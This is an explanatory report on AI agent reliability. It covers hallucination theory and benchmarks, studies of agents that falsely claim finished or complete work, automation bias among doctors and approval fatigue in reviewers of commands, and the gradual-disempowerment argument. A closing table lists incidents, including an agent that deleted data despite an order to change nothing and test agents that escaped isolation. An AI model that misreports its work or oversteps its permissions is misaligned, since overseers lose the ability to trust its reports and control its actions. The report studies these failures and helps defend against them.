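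With the agent that reports a backup when none exists, an engineer can find out by varying two things: whether the agent has the log that records the failure, and whether admitting the failure would halt its task. With 100 runs of each combination, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Log available? | Would the truth halt the task? | False reports if the agent is inventing | False reports if they serve a purpose |
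|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 40 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 55 |

An agent mostly stops making things up when it has the evidence. Deliberate falsehoods depend on the stakes, and continue even when the agent can see the log. If false reports stayed common in all four rows, the cause might be a habit, perhaps learned because graders had rewarded any report of success. The engineer should also vary the wording and setting, since a detail as small as a fishing trip can affect the agent's behaviour.

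Asking the model directly is much less informative. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good conduct. The model then expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse in other situations than models that had not been trained on these documents.

If the agent is making things up, the remedy is to give it better information and check that it has used that information. In *Worse Together*, for example, agents often placed a group order before reading messages from the others. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed honoured the user's request, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the task without the block.

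Better information doesn't stop an agent from lying on purpose, and may even help it lie more convincingly. Developers have to find what rewards the lying and change it, while operators restrict what the agent can do in the meantime. Penalising the lies that a monitor catches is not enough, because the lies it misses are still rewarded, and training may favour lies of that kind.

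## Do fabrication and unreliability fade as models improve?

Newer models make fewer mistakes on most tests, so perhaps they also make fewer things up when they lack evidence, as when an agent invents a backup. How much fabrication declines depends on why models invent things, because greater capability removes some of the causes and leaves others in place.

### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as an ordinary statistical error. It compares generating a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true, and proves that a model that would judge badly must also generate falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

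The proof turns the model into a judge. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so a researcher can count a statement as true if its probability is above a certain threshold. A model that almost never generated falsehoods would give them very little probability, and this test would expose them. If the test often goes wrong, the model must be generating many falsehoods:

*g* ≥ 2*j* − *v*/*e* − δ

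Here *g* is the share of the model's output that is false, and *j* is the share of statements the test misjudges when half are true statements from the training text and half are random falsehoods. The numbers of valid and false responses are *v* and *e*, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so *v*/*e* is about 0.005. If the test misjudges 20 per cent of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 39 per cent of the model's responses about birthdays will be false.

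Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. A model can work out the plural of a noun it has never met, but not a stranger's date of birth. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. (The exact bound is a little lower. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, it comes to about 18 per cent.)

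If many of the facts in a text appear only once, the text has probably left out many others, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next bird will belong to a species she has never seen.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to models that answer about as often as people do in the training text, whether or not they have learned the answer. Pre-training produces such models because it pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up questions in a fixed database, use a calculator for sums and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, and the bound would not apply to it because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in its training text, which makes δ large.

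An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, also used an odd definition of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version also works with the ordinary meaning of falsehood.

Some hallucinations disappear as models improve. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The model processes the word as tokens such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. But reasoning could not have given it a birthday it had never seen. Similarly, even a brilliant agent can't work out by reasoning alone whether last night's backup succeeded,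 so it has to check or report that the result is unknown.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but developers compete on tests that discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, guessing never scores less than declining to answer, and it sometimes scores more. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a one in 365 chance of earning the point.

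"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores zero. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.75.

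| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to different stakes. Someone collecting ideas for a party may welcome a guess, while an engineer about to delete a database might want 99 per cent confidence, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer.

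Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but marking answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Post-training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

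The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but how much it contributes to hallucination in practice is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both marking schemes and compare them.

### Knowing more without guessing less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, developed by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, and declining to answer has no penalty, so guessing improves the expected score only when a model is more than 50 per cent confident.

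The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 59 per cent therefore gave wrong answers to 59 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59 per cent of all questions.

Artificial Analysis gave figures for leading models in two announcements in fall 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* in October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* in November. To see what they mean, imagine that each model had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly (an invented number), leaving 40:

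| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among the other 40 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | about 24 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | about 4 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2 | 58 |

All of these are leading models from the same season, so a model can be capable without guessing often. Settings may matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4 per cent at medium effort.

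A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8 per cent, better than most leading models. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first for correct answers but only 15th for avoiding wrong ones when it couldn't answer correctly. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79 per cent of questions correctly. Those two numbers imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than half of the 21 or so it did not get right.

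Net scores have nevertheless risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best score was 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Fable 5.2 still reached 67.

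People who ask the best models factual questions now get far fewer false answers than they did a year ago. Much of this improvement can come simply from models answering more questions correctly. Suppose two models have the same hallucination rate of 57 per cent, meaning that they give a wrong answer to 57 per cent of the questions they don't get right and decline to answer the rest. If one gets 40 of 100 questions right, it gives about 34 wrong answers, and if the other gets 79 right, it gives about 12. But when the better model can't answer a question correctly, the user is still as likely to get a false answer as before.

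OpenAI's own figures also show a large improvement. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent, against 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it changed these figures to 2 and 9.4 per cent. In both versions, the new model's rate is at most about a third of the old one's. These rates are not comparable with Artificial Analysis's, which leave out every question the model gets right.

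### Reports of work that never happened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that agents often report their own actions falsely, at least in long reviews of documents and code. They do this even though they don't have to recall an obscure fact, because the record of their actions is in the text they have just processed.

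The researchers gave 12 models five jobs, such as checking the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job required the agent to review a set of files small enough for the model to process in full. The instructions were neutral and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared this report with the log of what the agent had opened. They marked generously, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

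In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Only about a fifth of these incomplete reviews disclosed the gap. In 52.8 per cent, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention that anything was missing. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Some of the results were:

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Misleading reports among the other runs |
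|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |

The more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were not reliably more honest about incomplete work. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased coverage, but agents still did not disclose the gaps in 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete.

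These reports hid defects, such as security faults, that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32 per cent. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77 per cent, but anyone reading their reports would at least know that the files still needed checking.

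Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of finished work. On an easy task, the model does the work and reports it. Longer tasks take more effort to complete, but claiming to have completed them is just as easy, and a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the work was done. OpenAI had tried to correct such behaviour in o3, an earlier model, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

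The percentages would probably be lower in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. They refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. An AI judge classified the final reports, although it relied on a mechanical count of the files.

Results from customer service are less extreme. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. The agents failed 1,730 times and told the customer that the job was done in 616 of those cases, which is 36 per cent of failures but only 6 per cent of all conversations.

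False claims of success made up 45 per cent of failures with airlines and 47 per cent with shops, where only the agent could see the records, but just 3 per cent in telephone support, where the simulated customer could also see whether the fix had worked. This suggests that expecting an independent check, or getting information from one, makes agents' reports more accurate. But telephone support differs from the other jobs in many ways, and Advani says that establishing the cause would require testing more settings like it.

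Other AI models were poor at detecting the false claims. The best AI judge rated a random false claim as more doubtful than a random genuine success at most 65 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Confident closing words misled the judges. A simple statistical program based on word patterns reached 83 per cent on new tasks.

False reports also occur in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real programming sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6 per cent of these episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions, the agent had misreported its own work. The count excludes false reports that developers missed or worked around without objecting.

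Between February 2025 and April 2026, such objections became less frequent overall, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. Agents seem to have improved faster at programming than at describing what they had done. However, when Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the increase in that share was too small in each to rule out chance, which weakens the evidence for this shift.

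Developers' tests show that training can greatly reduce false reports. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which fell from 65.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 per cent with Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs in the study by Smyth and colleagues. A model can evidently be honest on one kind of task and not on another, so an operator can't judge from a good result on a developer's test how far to trust the model's reports on a different job.

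Progress isn't steady from one version to the next either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed an operator's instructions to assert things that contradicted information it had.

### Small error rates in long tasks

Even a low error rate matters when an agent takes many steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false statement and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false statement in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent reduces this to about 5 per cent, but it returns to about 39 per cent if people then give the agent tasks ten times as long.

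Independence is a strong assumption. If every step were wrong in one run out of 100 and the other runs had no errors, the average would still be 1 per cent per step, but only 1 per cent of runs would contain an error. If no run contained more than one error, the same average would mean that half of the runs contained one. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, because one false statement can lead to others.

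An error also does less harm if the agent corrects it. If an agent makes a false statement in 1 per cent of steps but catches nine out of ten of them before acting, the chance that at least one gets through in 50 steps falls to about 5 per cent. An agent can catch errors by checking a result against a file or a test. The performance of Advani's AI judges suggests that rereading a confident summary is less likely to help.

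### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this and other aspects of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, make a case for safeguards that relies partly on companies being slow to adopt unreliable systems.

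The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant on jobs such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made some tools fail.

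Their measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of attempts. The first always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. An operator can plan around those failures, but not around those of the second agent, which completes every task in three attempts out of five and has a consistency of only 0.04.

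Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness (how well an agent copes with changed conditions) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results) into an overall reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, this score rose only a little, while accuracy rose much more. The score improved moderately in customer service and barely on the GAIA benchmark. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

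Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. This is useful but not sufficient, because a model that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed. The ability to tell successes from failures generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

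Recent models were also much less likely to break the rules of the customer service tasks, for example by changing a booking without authorisation. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues kept these results out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The headline finding of small gains therefore leaves out one of the areas in which agents improved most.

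The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and the researchers used only one set of supporting software for each. An AI judge decided whether agents had broken the rules. Five attempts at each task are too few to reveal occasional failures reliably. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will pass all five about 59 per cent of the time. The researchers also turned off one source of randomness where they could, so agents may be less consistent in normal use.

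The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It did not include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini 4 models, Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which are considerably more capable and could also be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but they expect people to keep finding tasks hard enough to make agents fail.

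They argue that an agent which completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable when it works alone. Raising the success rate doesn't fully solve this. If an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day improves from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy, the number of wrong refunds falls from 100 to 10. But if nothing distinguishes those 10 from the others, someone must still check all 1,000 to catch them. If the wrong ones were always among 50 that the agent had marked as doubtful, checking those 50 would be enough.

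## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

Many plans for controlling AI depend on people finding a few unmarked errors among many correct results, and European Union law requires human oversight of some systems. The main obstacle is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software.

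### Why mostly correct output is hard to check

People who rely too much on a machine make two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An engineer might approve a deletion because the agent reports a backup, even though the backup folder open on the screen is empty. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. The engineer might never open the folder because the agent raised no alarm.

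Carelessness only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced the problem to how people divide their attention. Someone who has made 200 checks and found no errors has good reason to spend their effort elsewhere.

Deferring to the machine is also the better policy on average. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer working alone manages 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the system will be right on 19 of those, so a reviewer who always defers will be right more often than one who never does. But always deferring catches none of the system's errors. To catch them, the reviewer has to recognise the four disagreements in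 which they are right.

Language models may make errors harder for reviewers to catch because they give reasons in fluent, confident prose whether or not they have evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that such explanations make advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The effect of a good track record is clearer. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

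| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real product, and users would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong on 30 per cent of images.

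### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training people to be critical of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

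Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the second group's cases contained a planted error, so if the errors caused the whole gap, it would be about 28 points on those cases. The gap appeared even though only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

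Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did measure how accurate physicians were without AI. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

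When the physicians had initially been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These are small numbers, and a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have been readier to see support in the sources. Still, it is sensible to check for support. On a subset of questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 93 per cent of the time when the majority saw support, and 66 per cent when they didn't. But this check fails when the sources seem to support a wrong answer, and an invented backup report with a plausible file name poses the same problem.

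Other studies differ widely in how much harm they find. Three of them counted how often people changed their answers after seeing the AI's:

| Task | Assessments | Wrong answers that AI advice helped correct | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions (Chanda and colleagues) | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Ear disease (*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*) | 1,300 | 384 | 46 |
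| Tumour cells in tissue samples (*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026)) | 560 | 29 | 38 |

In the first two, AI advice did far more good than harm. In the third, experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample, and the advice misled them more often than it corrected them. Time pressure made their errors larger but no more frequent.

The harm was rarer still in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists did worse with AI in 32 of 5,264 observations. But the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled.

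More scepticism doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. When clinicians in the ear study disagreed with the AI and rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was correct 32 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent when they accepted it. Reviewers need to know when to doubt the AI, and general distrust doesn't help them identify bad advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

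A warning about the particular case can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another randomised trial with planted errors, 72 physicians consulted a newer version of ChatGPT. Half also saw its general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, which the researchers based on ratings by three other AI models. With this information, which did not come from ChatGPT itself, they scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

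### Invented cases in court

In ordinary work, people can miss even the AI errors that should be among the easiest to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, which they could have discovered by looking the cases up. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

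The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Charlotin's database of decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It includes people who represented themselves as well as lawyers. The database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

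Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, and largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The 2,334 cases in the database are very few compared with the millions that courts handle, but the database can only include fabrications that somebody noticed. In each case, the person who filed the document had not checked it well enough, if at all, and someone else found the error later. Courts are unusually good at finding these errors because an opponent gains from exposing a false citation, whereas nobody has a similar reason to go through an office agent's refunds.

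Subtler errors may also replace the obvious ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. After learning of the mistake, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A reviewer would have had to read the decisions to find the error, because looking up the case names would only have confirmed that the cases existed.

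Science has a weaker check on errors than the courts do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Moderators at preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Most references are real, so an editor who looked up a handful in each paper would usually find nothing wrong.

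### Approving an agent's commands

A reviewer can take time to check a citation, but a person who supervises an agent often has to decide within seconds whether to approve an action. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Over time, people stopped paying close attention to these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

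Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to think harder about a plan, which sets the direction of the work, than about a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off, so many users avoid the requests altogether.

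To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

People might be more careful with their own files than paid testers who had nothing at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, the decline during a session is what one would expect from research on attention, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that people who must approve every action end up approving without checking.

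The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little to an automated check. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Consider an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, 1 per cent of them wrong. The number of wrong actions that get past a reviewer depends heavily on the reviewer's attention:

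| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 2 |
| Distracted | 30% | 7 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers on average | 13.6% | about 9 |
| As good as the testers after 50 requests | 5% | 9 or 10 |

Spending 30 seconds on each action would take the attentive reviewer in the top row more than eight hours a day, which is a full-time job without breaks. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make the company safer. If a new model makes only three errors a day instead of ten, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30 per cent of them instead of 80, about two errors a day still get through, as before.

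### Why cancer screening went better

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

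Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. False alarms did not increase, as 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got an all-clear in both groups. The radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers and colleagues then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI did not make screening unacceptably worse. For patients, these results matter more than experiments with planted errors, because they come from real screening and include the effects of any automation bias the radiologists had.

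It is less clear how often the radiologists corrected the software. The trial compared the results of two ways of working, so screening could have improved mainly because the software was good. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study also read mammograms, and they did badly when the suggestions were wrong. The two findings are compatible if the Swedish software rarely made errors that misled its users.

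Several features of screening made the arrangement easier to trust. The task is narrow, because each mammogram raises the same question of whether the woman needs further tests, and radiologists could already answer it without AI. Researchers can also measure how often a low risk score is wrong by comparing scores with later diagnoses, so hospitals can reserve the second radiologist for women at higher risk. Finally, the results can be checked later. Further tests show whether a suspicious mark was cancer, and the two-year follow-up reveals many of the cancers that everyone missed.

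Few of these conditions hold for an agent that edits code, answers customers and pays invoices in the same afternoon. Its tasks vary, and it may fail at one that it completed yesterday. Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, surface quickly, but a company may not discover that it has no backup until it needs one.

Confirming whether an AI was right helps only if people learn from the result. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a drug. The physicians saw results showing that all the patients were equally sensitive, but struggled to learn this when it contradicted the AI's classification.

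### Losing control by deferring

A reviewer who approves everything still has the authority to refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that whole societies could end up in a similar situation, through a process they call gradual disempowerment. It needs no sudden takeover and no AI system that seeks power:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper choice than people for more and more work, including decisions. Organisations that keep people in those roles fall behind.
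2. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, needs less from its citizens.
3. Losses of influence reinforce one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, which then change how the economy works.
4. Eventually, people can no longer reverse the process, even if they want to.

This would be a passive loss of control, and a strict one if it were permanent. Each step could look sensible to the person taking it. For example, deferring to the machine looks sensible to a reviewer who is usually wrong when they disagree with it.

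Critics question whether the process would run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Accidents, public anger or new laws could interrupt that progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Disempowerment would be permanent only if they also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. For example, a refund manager who has stopped reading can start again, unless the company no longer employs anyone who knows how refunds should work.

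Another reply is that people with well-aligned AI could ask it where an arrangement is heading, and refuse any that would take away their influence. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a forum post presenting the argument, Matthew Barnett suggests instead that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, for example, and few people now regret it. Barnett questions whether the outcome would be bad, but accepts that people might lose control.

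Some critics accept parts of the argument. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. The whole argument is still a forecast about institutions over many years. Experiments in which doctors defer to a chatbot for an hour make its starting point more believable, but they can't show that whole societies would be unable to turn back.

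Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on hallucination, since a perfectly accurate system would give people even more reason to defer to it. Frequent, obvious hallucinations may slow the process, because embarrassment and penalties, such as the fines for lawyers, push people to check. The worst case is a system that hallucinates so rarely that people stop checking, and so plausibly that anyone who does check is likely to miss the error.

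In that case, hallucination can take away the information people need to notice that they should take a decision back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, treats deference as disempowering if, for example, it gives people a distorted picture of reality, but not as harmful in itself. Hallucination also makes asking AI for a warning less useful, since people would need another way to check the answer.

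Checking a model's claims against published sources may also become less reliable. Yin warns that invented references are entering the scientific literature, which both people and AI systems draw on. Someone who distrusts a model's claim and looks it up may find a published paper that supports it by citing a source that never existed.

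## Have safeguards held in practice?

Besides human review, operators rely on instructions, access limits, monitoring, backups and tests before release. Five bodies of evidence from 2025 and 2026 show how some of these safeguards have worked outside experiments:

| Case | Main safeguards | Did they hold? | Who noticed the problem | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An order to change nothing; a rollback function | The order failed, the rollback worked | The user, when he returned to his project | The deletion |
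| Loss of Control Observatory, 2025–26 | Mostly instructions and approval rules | Unknown overall, because people mainly post failures | Users, who posted about it | Varies, but most cases did little harm |
| OpenAI–Hugging Face, May–July 2026 | Isolation of the agents; security alerts | Isolation failed; alerts worked, but staff let the test continue | OpenAI staff in May, Hugging Face in July | Most of the access, but not the copying of data |
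| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests before release | Yes | OpenAI | The release plan |
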